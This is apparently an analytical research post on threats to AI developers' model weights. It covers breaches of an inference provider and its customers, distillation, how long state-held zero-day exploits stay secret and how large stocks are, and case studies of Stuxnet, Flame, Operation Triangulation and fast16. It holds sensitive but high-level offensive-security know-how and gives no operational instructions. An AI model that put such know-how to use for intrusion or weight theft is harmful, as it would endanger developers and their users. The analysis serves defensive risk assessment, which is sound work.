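4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension where Cursor's users would download it. Up to 5,000 users may have received it in about 11 hours.

Cursor stresses that Anthropic did not publish the malicious copy and that the attacker did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. But most people who install Claude Code are programmers, and some programmers work for AI developers. A key lost by an inference firm could therefore have given the attacker access to a laptop inside a company that had never dealt with Fireworks. Cursor also has close ties to an AI developer, since its notice lists the Grok Bot assistant among its products and says that the attack didn't affect it.

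This chain took some patience, but none of the steps Cursor describes needed a zero-day. The attacker read through stolen files, found a credential, tried it and repeated the process. The SVR did much the same with Microsoft's email.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, received the slowest warning. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that Fireworks first got in touch on the evening of 2 November, when only synthetic test data seemed to be involved. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks a day later. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have reached customer data. That data included transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI, and fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces were affected.

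Uber therefore heard three days after Fireworks discovered the first break-in, while Notion heard 27 days after that discovery and nine days after the discovery of the second. It isn't clear which break-in exposed Notion's data. David also notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. A customer that waits for its partner's warning before changing its keys may give the thief weeks to use them.

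### Whether anyone took frontier weights

No public account of these incidents reports the theft of a frontier model's weights. The Mythos group could use a frontier model but not copy it. The callers who reached Google's Salesforce database took business contacts.

Fireworks comes closest. In its first bulletin, it said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. A month later it said the break-in had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights. Fireworks hasn't said whose they were. Because its business is built on open models, the most likely candidates are versions that customers had adapted for their own use. These could be valuable to those customers but would not be the latest model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

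"Incomplete" could also mean either that the customer hadn't finished training the model or that the thief copied only some of its files. A model nine-tenths of the way through training may have been almost as good as the finished product, whereas nine-tenths of a finished model's files could be useless without the rest. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the bulletin, uses a word that means "unfinished", which fits the first reading, but a translator's choice of word isn't conclusive. According to the same summary, Fireworks found no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Fireworks' main service keeps neither by default, so there may have been little for an intruder to collect.

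The lack of a known theft should give little comfort. Fireworks revised its account within five weeks, as Microsoft did after the SVR read its email, so an early statement that there is "no evidence" of something deserves limited weight. Some kinds of theft are also more likely to become known than others. Uber notified state attorneys general because the thief took people's personal details. If a thief copied only weights, there would be no drivers to warn, no malicious extension for users to find and no surprising bill.

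The known intruders were also fairly weak opponents. The Mythos group were curious enthusiasts, and Fireworks blames criminals who wanted to resell access. If such people can get this far through partners, a state can too, and would be less likely to show a journalist what it found.

### How much risk partners add

A simple calculation suggests that a developer's partners matter far more than its own defences. Suppose that someone has a 2 percent chance of breaking into the developer in a given year, and a 5 percent chance of breaking into each of its ten partners. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of the eleven organisations falls is

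1 − 0.98 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 41.3 percent.

If the developer spends heavily and halves its own risk to 1 percent, the total risk drops only to 40.7 percent. It drops to about 24 percent if the partners halve their risks instead.

People who sell security reviews of suppliers could be tempted to stop there. But the calculation treats a leak of email addresses and a theft of weights as the same event. If the question is about weights, only organisations that hold weights belong in it. Suppose that two of the ten partners do, because they are the cloud companies that run the model:

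| Organisations counted | Chance that at least one falls | After the developer halves its own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and ten partners, 5% each | 41.3% | 40.7% |
| Developer and two cloud hosts, 5% each | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Developer and two cloud hosts, 1% each | 4.0% | 3.0% |

*Invented yearly figures, assuming independent break-ins and a 2 percent risk at the developer to begin with.*

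The last row may be the most realistic, if large cloud companies guard their systems better than a typical startup does. In that row, the developer cuts the total by a quarter by improving its own security, so the spending is still worthwhile. Even this row overstates the risk to weights, because an intruder inside a cloud company still has to find the weights and copy them out.

The other eight partners still matter because they may hold keys or information that help an intruder reach an organisation that does have weights. Cursor's attacker started with one partner's key and reached a different part of the business, and the Mythos group needed a leak from one partner to use a login from another. Adding up separate risks leaves out combinations like these.

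It also assumes that partners fail independently, but many share suppliers, software and customers, so their failures are often linked. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one fault at the testing firm Irregular affected four AI developers.

Suppose that half of each partner's 5 percent risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a shared event, such as a flaw in software they all use, that exposes all ten to hackers at once. The shared event has a 2.5 percent chance of happening each year. The chance that the developer or at least one partner is hacked is then about 26 percent, well below the original 41, because more of the break-ins happen in the same years. But the chance that all ten partners are hacked together rises from about one in ten trillion to 2.5 percent. The shared event is the more serious danger for a developer that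 relies on one partner to catch another's failure, or that plans to move its work to a second host if the first is hacked.

The 5 percent figure describes an ordinary year, in which criminals attack whoever looks weak. It would not apply to a state that wanted one developer's weights. A patient state could study all ten partners and try each in turn. If it had a 30 percent chance against each, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 97 percent chance of getting into at least one. It could also target the partners that held the weights, and would need its best tools only if those partners were as hard to break into as the developer.

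### Imitating a model without stealing it

The cheapest route to a developer's work may be distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Developers often distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions, and the dispute is over doing this to another company's model against its wishes.

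A distiller mainly needs a great many answers, and stolen accounts could supply them. If a model costs $20 per million tokens, the $100,000 that Mandiant saw charged to one victim in a day would buy five billion tokens, or five million answers of 1,000 tokens each. Greig describes a growing black market for such access but doesn't connect it with the Chinese companies, which may have had simpler ways to open accounts. Still, anyone whose accounts the developer had blocked would have a reason to buy there.

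For a company that mainly wants a competitive product, distillation reduces the need to steal weights. Axelrod and Iliev's model helps to show by how much. Suppose a frontier model's weights are worth 100 to a state and a distilled imitation is worth 70. Stealing the weights then adds only 30, so a state that would risk its best exploit only for a gain of at least 50 should leave it unused. It would then be unsurprising to see no known weight thefts, even if the state could carry one out.

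If the developer then blocks distillation, and the best available imitation is worth only 20, stealing the weights adds 80, so the same state should now use its exploit. A developer that blocks distillation without also protecting its weights better could therefore make a serious attack more likely. This isn't a reason to allow distillation, since a rival would then get most of the benefit anyway.

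Distillation has limits, so weights are still worth stealing for some purposes. A distiller usually sees only the model's finished text, while someone with the weights can also see the probability the model gave to every alternative word, which is much more useful for training another model. An imitation may also lack the skill that an intelligence agency wants. A model that has learned to write good business emails is of little use for finding zero-days, and a developer is likely to watch most closely for the questions that would teach the more dangerous skill.

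Distillation also requires sending questions to the model. Anyone with an account can do this with a public model, but only about 50 outside organisations were supposed to have access to Mythos Preview. Anyone trying to distil it would have had to go through one of them or through a contractor, and send millions of questions without being noticed. Outsiders cannot distil a model that the developer keeps entirely to itself, so a state that wants such a model has to steal the weights or the know-how, or do the research itself.

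## How long secret exploits last and how many states hold

A state would probably need secret exploits, perhaps several at once, to steal weights from a developer that had closed its easy routes. How many it has ready depends on how many it finds or buys each year and how long each one stays secret. One study has measured how long exploits last. There is much less evidence of how many each state holds, and it comes mostly from leaks, prices and the exploits that defenders catch in use.

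### How RAND estimated an exploit's life

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits that a private research group had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. RAND later cited this study in its report on model weights. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its collection of exploits is a rough stand-in for a state's.

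Three analysts looked for the date BUSBY found each flaw and the date it became public, if it had. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching databases, mailing lists and the wider web. They had enough information to estimate the lifetimes of 127 exploits.

About half of those 127 were still secret when the study ended in March 2016. If an exploit was three years old and still secret, its life was at least three years, but nobody could say how much longer it would be. Leaving such exploits out would make the average too short, because long-lived exploits are the most likely to outlast a study. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The method takes each year of life separately:

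| Year of life | Secret at the start | Became public | Study ended first | Share still secret at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 127 | 26 | 5 | 79% |
| Second | 96 | 10 | 7 | 71% |
| Third | 79 | 8 | 9 | 63% |

In the second year, for example, 96 exploits were at risk of becoming public, but the study ended before seven of them completed the year. Counting each of those seven as half an exploit leaves 92.5. Ten became public, or about 11 percent, so 89 percent survived the year. Multiplying that by the 79 percent that survived the first year gives about 71 percent surviving both years.

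Roughly 20 percent of the exploits were still secret after ten years, and hardly any were old enough to show what happened next. Ablon and Bogart therefore had to extrapolate to calculate an average life. They fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that a secret exploit is equally likely to become public in any year, however old it is. The best-fitting rate was 0.145 a year, which gives an average life of 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. Individual exploits varied far more, with a quarter becoming public within about 18 months and a quarter lasting more than nine and a half years.

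The exponential curve slightly overestimates how many exploits stay secret early on. It predicts that 87 percent should still be secret after one year, but the real figure was 79 percent. By the third year the gap is small, with 65 percent predicted and 63 percent observed.

Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted a long life for an exploit, including the operating system it attacked and whether the software's source code was public. Their data included only 63 exploits that became public, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

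Once BUSBY had a promising flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, with a range from one day to 955. Developers interviewed for the study said that finding the flaw usually took longer, between two weeks and three months. A state that loses an exploit might therefore replace it within a few months, if its staff can find another flaw in the same software.

### What one supplier's records leave out

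All of these figures come from one unnamed group, which withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive. Those exploits may well have been among its best.

The average of 6.9 years also leaves out 21 flaws that vendors removed by accident while rewriting their code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lose most of their exploits this way. Such an exploit still works against a company running the old version, but not against one that updates promptly. An exploit may therefore stay useful for well under 6.9 years against an AI developer that keeps its software current.

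Exploits that BUSBY bought didn't last as long. Nine of the 207 relied on outside researchers, and seven of those became public after an average of 1.4 years. Seven is a small sample, but bought exploits may become public sooner because the seller has other customers or because the flaw was easy to find. A state that buys most of its exploits could have to replace them much more often than one that finds its own.

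None of the developers Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought a customer had exposed an exploit by using it. If they were right, using an exploit adds little to the risk of losing it, and a state would have little reason to save it under Axelrod and Iliev's rule. But sellers seldom learn whether or how their customers use an exploit, so they would have trouble knowing if use had exposed it.

The study's other well-known result is that about 5.7 percent of a stock becomes public within a year. This is much lower than the first-year figure in the survival table, where 26 of 127 exploits became public, because the two figures count different things. To get the 5.7 percent, Ablon and Bogart went through the collection year by year, discarded the exploits that had already become public, and took the median of the yearly losses. The collection they used included flaws whose status they couldn't determine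 and flaws that vendors had removed by accident, which lowers the percentage. A median also gives little weight to unusually bad years. The rate of 0.145 is therefore the better guide to how fast a stock of working exploits shrinks, and 5.7 percent is probably too low.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two parties independently reported the same serious flaw to the software's maker. According to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*, their first version put the rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year, roughly three times RAND's figure. In that version, they also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

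The security researcher Dave Aitel checked their data on Google's Chrome browser almost immediately and published the results on his blog, CyberSecPolitics (2017). Of 3,397 flaws, 468 were marked as duplicates. Most of these came from fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes. Often a single fuzzer had hit the same flaw repeatedly, and Google's system had logged each crash as a new report. Aitel thought perhaps 45 of the 468 were real rediscoveries, or 1.3 percent of all 3,397 flaws. He said a professional hacking firm would find a rediscovery rate of 5 percent a year believable and 20 percent suspicious.

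In Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, the two researchers accepted that they had wrongly counted automatic duplicates, and withdrew the claim about the government's flaws. The revised paper, published in October, gives these rates:

| Software | Flaws examined | Found by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
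| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The Chrome figure started at about 14 percent, fell to between 6 and 9 percent in the first correction and then rose to 10.8 percent, so it depends heavily on how the researchers classify reports. Before the revision appeared, Aitel had written that a rate of 15 percent could not be right, and again blamed fuzzers. The revised paper still counts a flaw as rediscovered when a person reports something that Google's own fuzzer had found. That is reasonable for estimating how soon Google will fix a flaw, but less so for judging whether a rival spy agency also has it.

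The result differs from RAND's partly because the two studies measured different events. Researchers who report flaws for a reward tend to search popular products with similar tools, so they should find the same flaws more often than a secretive team that searches unusual places. But a report usually leads to a patch, after which nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. If the makers had left the flaws unpatched for years, as happens with a secret exploit, more people would have found them.

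Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, but that it matters more to governments how often a rival state finds them in secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris didn't measure that either. Two agencies could hold the same exploit for years without either knowing that the other had it.

### The arithmetic of a stock

If exploits have exponential lifetimes with a mean of 6.9 years, the share that survives t years is e^(−t/6.9). A stock of 100 falls to about 87 after one year and to 65 after three. The owner therefore needs about 14 new exploits a year to keep the stock at 100. Other rates of loss give quite different answers:

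| Share lost each year | Left from 100 after three years | New exploits needed each year to keep 100 | Stock that 14 new exploits a year can maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's yearly median) | 84 | 6 | About 250 |
| 13.5% (mean life of 6.9 years) | 65 | 14 | About 100 |
| 20% (RAND's first-year losses) | 51 | 20 | 70 |
| 50% (invented) | 13 | 50 | 28 |

The last row shows what might happen if AI tools that find flaws made exploits much harder to keep secret. The same research team that maintains about 100 exploits today would then have only 28, unless the tools also helped it find more.

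BUSBY's records fit the second row quite well. The group acquired 207 exploits in 14 years, or about 15 a year. At the end of that period, 79 of them attacked flaws that were still secret, and the status of another 24 was uncertain. Including the 20 to 30 that it withheld, BUSBY probably had about 100 to 130 working exploits. It was a private supplier, so a leading intelligence agency could presumably hold at least as many, if only by buying from several such groups.

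Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour behind an average exploit at about $30,000, not counting searches that found nothing. In 2017 most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Even at the top price, 14 exploits a year would cost $4.2 million, less than half the budget RAND assigns to a single OC4 operation. Exploits for phones and other hard targets can cost far more, but a state doesn't need to fill its whole stock with those.

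Even a large stock may not contain the right exploit for a particular target. BUSBY's 207 exploits covered products from 64 vendors, an average of about three each. A thief of model weights needs exploits for the software that one developer runs, and may have to use several in a row. If an operation needs three, the chance that all three stay secret for a year is e^(−3/6.9), or 65 percent, the same as the chance that one exploit lasts three years. A state planning a long operation would want spares for each step.

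### Google's count of zero-days in use

Defenders see exploits only when somebody uses them. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. Google attributed 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026):

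| Certain or probable user | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware firms and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Groups that want money | 9 |
| Unknown | 48 |

Spyware firms sell tools for secretly monitoring people's phones and computers. This was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to them than to state espionage groups. States may still matter as much as before, because most of the firms Google follows sell mainly to states. If states were behind all 18 zero-days attributed to spyware firms, they were behind 33 of the 42 that Google attributed to anyone. Because more than half of the total is unattributed, state espionage groups could have directly used anywhere from 15 to 63.

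Correctly attributing all 90 would still not show how many exploits any state holds. Suppose one state has 20 exploits and uses 10 of them in a year, while another has 500 and uses 50. If five from each state are detected, both add five to Google's count, although the second state's stock is 25 times as large. Detected exploits also stop being secret once vendors release patches, so the count is closer to a record of lost exploits than a measure of current stocks.

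Changes from year to year are no easier to interpret. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025, but that doesn't show that North Korea had run out. Browser zero-days fell to less than 10 percent of the total. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browsers have become harder to attack and partly because attackers have become better at hiding, but the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

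Detection also depends on which devices attackers target. Google counted 14 zero-days in routers, firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, but thinks this is probably too low because most of these devices can't run monitoring software. Its count for phones rose from nine to 15, partly because some attackers had to combine three or more flaws, each of which Google counts separately, and partly because researchers recovered more of these combinations in full. So the count can rise when attacks become harder or when defenders get better at investigating them.

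Google's count proves that several states can obtain zero-days and are willing to use them. Each state's count is a minimum, and the true figure may be far higher.

### Leaks from the NSA, the CIA and a contractor

Stolen collections give a more direct view, because they can include exploits that no defender has caught. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish CIA documents under the name Vault 7, which revealed part of the agency's collection of software flaws. Both leaks show that American agencies kept secret exploits, which can't be inferred from deceptive emails or public silence.

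Neither leak shows how large the collections were. Herr and colleagues looked at five serious flaws among the Shadow Brokers' tools and noted that somebody else had already found and used one of them, which led the software's maker to patch it. That gives a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but they warned that nobody knew what share of the NSA's stock had leaked. Five flaws are also too few for a useful percentage. If they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 70 percent.

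Researchers at Columbia University estimated that the NSA held between 50 and 250 flaws in a given year, according to Herr and Schneier. If flaws last 6.9 years on average, the agency would need between 7 and 36 new ones a year to maintain that stock. BUSBY's output falls within that range, so the estimate is at least plausible. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Joyce's statement that the NSA held very few zero-days, unless he considered 50 or more to be few or meant only the most valuable ones.

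Spending gives another rough check on how many exploits a state holds. Ablon and Bogart mention a news report that the US government spent $25 million on exploits in 2013. At $250,000 each, that would buy 100 a year. The government would then have about 140 at any time if each lasted 1.4 years, like the ones BUSBY bought, or about 690 if each lasted 6.9 years. This range is so wide that the budget alone does little to narrow down the number, and several agencies may have bought the same exploit.

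A more recent leak came from a supplier, Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, according to Uren (2025) in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, over three years he stole at least eight exploit components meant for sale only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that openly offers exploits to customers including the Russian government.

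Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* identifies the broker as Operation Zero and puts the contracts at $4 million, or about $500,000 per tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that Williams also agreed to provide technical support after the sale for further payment. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. A federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026).

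In the Trenchant case, a single contractor had at least eight tools worth millions of dollars to a foreign buyer. The case also shows why a state's own research is a poor guide to what it can do. If the broker passed the tools on, Russia gained exploits that its own researchers may never have found. A victim who later discovered one of them would have struggled to work out who built it and who used it.

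RAND's figure of 6.9 years doesn't account for the risk of theft, because it measures only the time until a flaw becomes public. If a thief sells an exploit to a rival state, the public may not learn of it for years, but the first owner no longer controls when it is exposed. An owner who suspected such a theft would have good reason to use the exploit soon or have the flaw patched.

### How the United States decides what to disclose

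An agency that finds a flaw can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. In the United States, several agencies make this choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh what the government could learn or do with the flaw against the harm to Americans if a criminal or a foreign state found it too. If the case for patching is stronger, the government is supposed to tell the maker, even though it will lose the use of the flaw as users install the patch.

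The dispute about rediscovery matters because the rate can determine whether a government should keep a flaw or disclose it. In a hypothetical case, a flaw is worth $10 million a year to American intelligence, and an enemy who found it could do $100 million of damage. If the chance of that damage within a year is 5.7 percent, the expected loss is $5.7 million and the government should keep the flaw, but at 20 percent the expected loss is $20 million and it should disclose. Clary argued that, if RAND's figures match the agencies' experience, an honestly run process would rarely lead to the disclosure of anything in the NSA's stock.

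The agencies can't do this calculation nearly as neatly, because they don't know which flaws a rival has found, and disclosing a flaw may reveal how an agency works or help others find similar ones. Clary quotes two critics, Aitel and Matt Tait, who thought the process couldn't settle such a mix of technical and operational questions.

Official secrecy makes it hard to tell how much the process reduces the reserve. The government first admitted that the process existed after allegations that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, which much of the web used. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), a set of conference slides, states that the process had led to disclosure more than 91 percent of the time since 2014, but doesn't explain what the percentage counts.

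Agencies can disclose most of the flaws they consider and still hold a large reserve. If they considered 200 flaws a year and disclosed 91 percent, they would keep 18 a year. With a mean life of 6.9 years, those would sustain a stock of about 124. The percentage also doesn't measure how long an agency used each flaw before disclosing it, or how valuable the remaining 9 percent were.

### Who saves exploits and who spreads them

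Google reports that Chinese espionage groups used at least 10 zero-days in 2025, twice as many as in 2024 and more than groups from any other state. Charrier and colleagues write that only the best-resourced groups used to have such exploits, and that Chinese groups now seem increasingly good at developing them and passing them to one another. More groups attack a flaw at about the time it becomes public, and they hit many victims at once. This evidence doesn't fit well with the idea of a hidden reserve, which suggests an agency that keeps its exploits to itself and uses each one rarely.

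Some of this evidence concerns flaws that were already public or about to be. An exploit loses much of its value when a patch comes out, so even an owner who has guarded it carefully for years has reason to use it as widely as possible before victims install the patch. Mass use at the end of an exploit's life is weak evidence of how its owner treated it earlier. Several separate groups using the same exploit months before anyone else knew of it would be stronger evidence.

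There is also some sign that Russian groups share zero-days. In July 2025 a criminal group with prominent Russian members used a zero-day that another Russian group, known for both crime and espionage, seems to have used in the same period. Charrier and colleagues don't establish whether one group gave it to the other or both bought it from the same seller.

A group has less reason to be careful with an exploit that other groups also have. Suppose ten groups have the same exploit, it is worth $1 million to each of them, and each use adds a 5 percent chance of exposing it. A group that uses it risks $50,000 of its own expected value, so it will use the exploit on any target worth more than that. The other nine together stand to lose another $450,000, but the first group doesn't bear that loss. A single agency that owned the exploit on behalf of all ten would save it for targets worth at least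 $500,000. Each group also has a reason to hurry, because the other nine might expose the exploit first.

Customers of spyware firms are in much the same position. If ten governments rent the same exploit and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it in a year, the exploit has only a 60 percent chance of lasting the year, compared with 95 percent for a single government. The seller may not mind much. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that it liked its exploits to stop working after about 18 months, as long as nobody else had discovered them, because customers then needed new ones. Most customers seemed content if an exploit lasted a year.

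An agency that finds its own exploits and shares them with nobody bears the whole loss when one becomes public, so it has the strongest reason to ration them. American agencies have another reason to be careful, because an exploit that a victim captures could be used against the many Americans who run the same software. The Record names China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates among the states behind the 15 zero-days, but not the United States. American agencies may use fewer zero-days or hide them better, or American researchers may be less willing to name those agencies.

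Frequent use of exploits can also mean that a state has many of them. A state that finds 50 a year may use them freely and still have more in reserve than a state that finds three and guards them closely. China may be adding to its supply by stealing from software companies. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, the intruders took technical material from their victims, possibly including source code. Charrier and colleagues warn that this could help them find new flaws in those companies' products.

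The same state can share some exploits widely and reserve others for a few people. A Chinese agency could let a dozen groups use its firewall exploits while a small team kept an exploit for the systems that large cloud companies run on. Google's count would include the firewall exploits, but it would include the cloud exploit only after somebody caught the team using it.

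## Operations in which states used their most advanced tools

Researchers have occasionally captured tools that seem to be among the most advanced a state holds in reserve. They can take these tools apart to learn which problems the makers had solved before anyone solved them publicly, something they can't learn from counting zero-days.

### Stuxnet and the offline plant

Stuxnet sabotaged the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges. Plants like this run their equipment with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, or PLCs. Engineers program a PLC from a Windows computer, which they often keep off the internet, so a deceptive email would not have reached it and the attackers could not have steered it from abroad. The security company Symantec took Stuxnet apart and worked out how the attack probably went:

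1. Someone brought Stuxnet into an organisation connected with the plant, perhaps on a USB drive and perhaps with the help of a recruited agent.
2. It copied itself from one Windows computer to the next until it reached one that programmed PLCs.
3. It checked that the equipment matched its target, then changed the PLC's instructions.
4. It hid the changes, so that an engineer who inspected the PLC would not see them.

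Symantec called the last step the first rootkit for a PLC. A rootkit is software that conceals an intruder's changes. The attackers had also stolen signing certificates from two companies and used them to make part of Stuxnet look legitimate to Windows.

UPI (2013) reported that Stuxnet destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges and probably averted a threatened Israeli attack. A state would risk many exploits for such a result. Symantec guessed that the core programming took five to ten developers about six months, or at most five person-years, whereas RAND allows 100 person-years for a single OC4 operation. Symantec's guess leaves out testers, managers, a replica of the plant's equipment and whatever spying produced the plant's designs, and these may have been the expensive parts.

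Symantec later found an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, that was in the wild by November 2007 and in development two years before that. It closed valves on some groups of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that this could damage many machines without making the operators suspicious. This version spread only through the engineers' project files and, according to eWeek, didn't exploit any Microsoft flaws. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but Symantec didn't identify it until more than five years later.

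Later versions used four zero-days and spread much more aggressively. The security company VirusBlokAda reported one of these versions in June 2010, a year after the earliest known sample of them, and by September about 100,000 computers were infected. The earlier version, which used no zero-days, stayed hidden about five times as long. The whole operation ran for at least 31 months before anyone reported it, much longer than the 17 months that Axelrod and Iliev used.

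### Flame's forged signature

Flame was a spying program that collected documents, keystrokes and conversations, mostly in Iran. Unnamed officials told the Washington Post that it was a joint American and Israeli project. Most unusually, it could install itself by posing as a genuine Windows update.

A Windows computer accepts an update if the update carries a valid signature that traces back to Microsoft. To sign a file, the signer first uses a hash function to turn it into a short string of bits (128 bits for the function MD5), then signs that string. If two files have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's makers built two certificates with the same MD5 hash. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the one that looked harmless, then attached Microsoft's signature to the other, which allowed its holder to sign software. An infected computer could then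 pose as Microsoft's update server and send Flame to other computers on the local network.

Cryptographers first produced two different inputs with the same MD5 hash in 2004, and in 2009 they showed how to forge a certificate. Microsoft knew about the problem and was moving to better hash functions, but it overlooked its licensing service.

Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped to invent the public method. When he analysed Flame in 2012, he found an unpublished variant of it and said that designing it had required "world-class cryptanalysis". Fillinger and Stevens later estimated, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, that each attempt took about 2^49.3 MD5 calculations, about 27 times as many as the 2^44.55 needed by the best published method. They still thought the work took real expertise but saw "no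 indications at all of superior techniques".

Flame's makers may not have needed a secret method, because free software for the same job had been available since mid-2009. But Stevens thought it reasonable to assume they had begun work before then, according to eWeek's *Flame Malware's Forged Certificate Suggests Nation-State Effort*.

Flame's makers may also have had something better and kept it back. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted by Network Computing, expected intelligence agencies to be very reluctant to expose a new technique by putting it in malware. But Fillinger and Stevens saw no reason for such caution at the time, because nobody had publicly shown how to reconstruct an attack like this from a single certificate, and Stevens had to develop a way to do it.

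Captured tools seldom provide evidence about the upper limit of a state's abilities, but Flame gives a faint hint. One reviewer of the paper noted that a state with enough computers could have searched by brute force instead of using clever mathematics. That would have taken about 2^64.85 calculations, or 48,000 times as many as the mathematical method. Flame's makers may have lacked the computing power, or they may simply have preferred the method they had.

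Iran's computer emergency team, Kaspersky and the Hungarian laboratory CrySyS found Flame in May 2012. It had been active since at least 2010 and possibly since 2007. Its makers chose each victim carefully, which may have helped it stay hidden.

### The iPhone attack on Kaspersky

Kaspersky, a Russian company, later became a target itself. After noticing suspicious traffic from several iPhones on its office Wi-Fi, it revealed in mid-2023 that attackers had broken into the phones of dozens of senior employees (SecurityWeek). The campaign, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, had probably been running since 2019 (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

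Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who investigated Operation Triangulation for Kaspersky, called it the most sophisticated chain of exploits they had ever seen. The attackers sent an iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone processed without showing the user anything. A flaw in an old font instruction let the attackers run code. They used a second flaw to read and write the phone's memory, then got past the hardware protection on its most sensitive parts. Next, they removed traces of the break-in and opened an invisible web page that checked whether they had the right victim. They used a further exploit and installed the spyware only after this check.

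The hardware step is still partly unexplained. The attackers wrote data to certain addresses on Apple's chips, together with a check value calculated from a secret table. Larin and colleagues found no trace of these addresses in Apple's firmware or published source code, so no Apple software seems to use them. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin worked out that the check value was an error-correcting code, which suggests that Apple's engineers used the feature for testing memory. The attackers might have discovered the feature by experiment, but they would have had to work out many unknowns at once. They might instead have had information from inside Apple or one of its suppliers.

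An easier route, such as a deceptive link, might have failed against Kaspersky, because its staff study malware for a living and are more likely than most people to recognise one. This attack didn't need them to click on anything. Kaspersky had helped to expose Flame, so a state could have gained a lot by learning what its staff knew about other operations.

Larin and colleagues don't name a state, and SecurityWeek describes the spyware as commercial. If it is, a company may have built it and rented it to a government.

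### Fast16, found after two decades

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of fast16, a sabotage program that targeted scientific calculations. Its oldest parts date from around 2005. SecurityWeek reports that the program also spread to other computers on the same network, so anyone who repeated a calculation on a second machine could get the same wrong answer.

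Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the programs that the Fast16 malware altered, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium becomes that dense only when explosives compress it inside a nuclear bomb. The malware then gradually lowered the calculated pressure, in one version towards 1 percent of its true value. The false results might have led a weapons designer to reject a good design or trust a bad one.

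Fast16 had separate rules for up to ten versions of the software, so its makers probably followed their victims' updates for years. They seem to have added the rules for one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the victims may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong.

Despite the specialised knowledge behind it, fast16 spread through weak passwords on shared folders, according to SC Media's *Fast16 malware*. An investigator who recorded only how it spread would have classed one of the most specialised tools ever found with everyday break-ins at careless companies. SC Media also notes that the NSA tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers refer to fast16, which suggests that the NSA knew about it but doesn't prove that the NSA made it.

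### How far ahead the attackers were

| Operation | What was new | Why an easier route might have failed | Likely value to the attacker | Time unseen | How it came to light | Delay before the public knew the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
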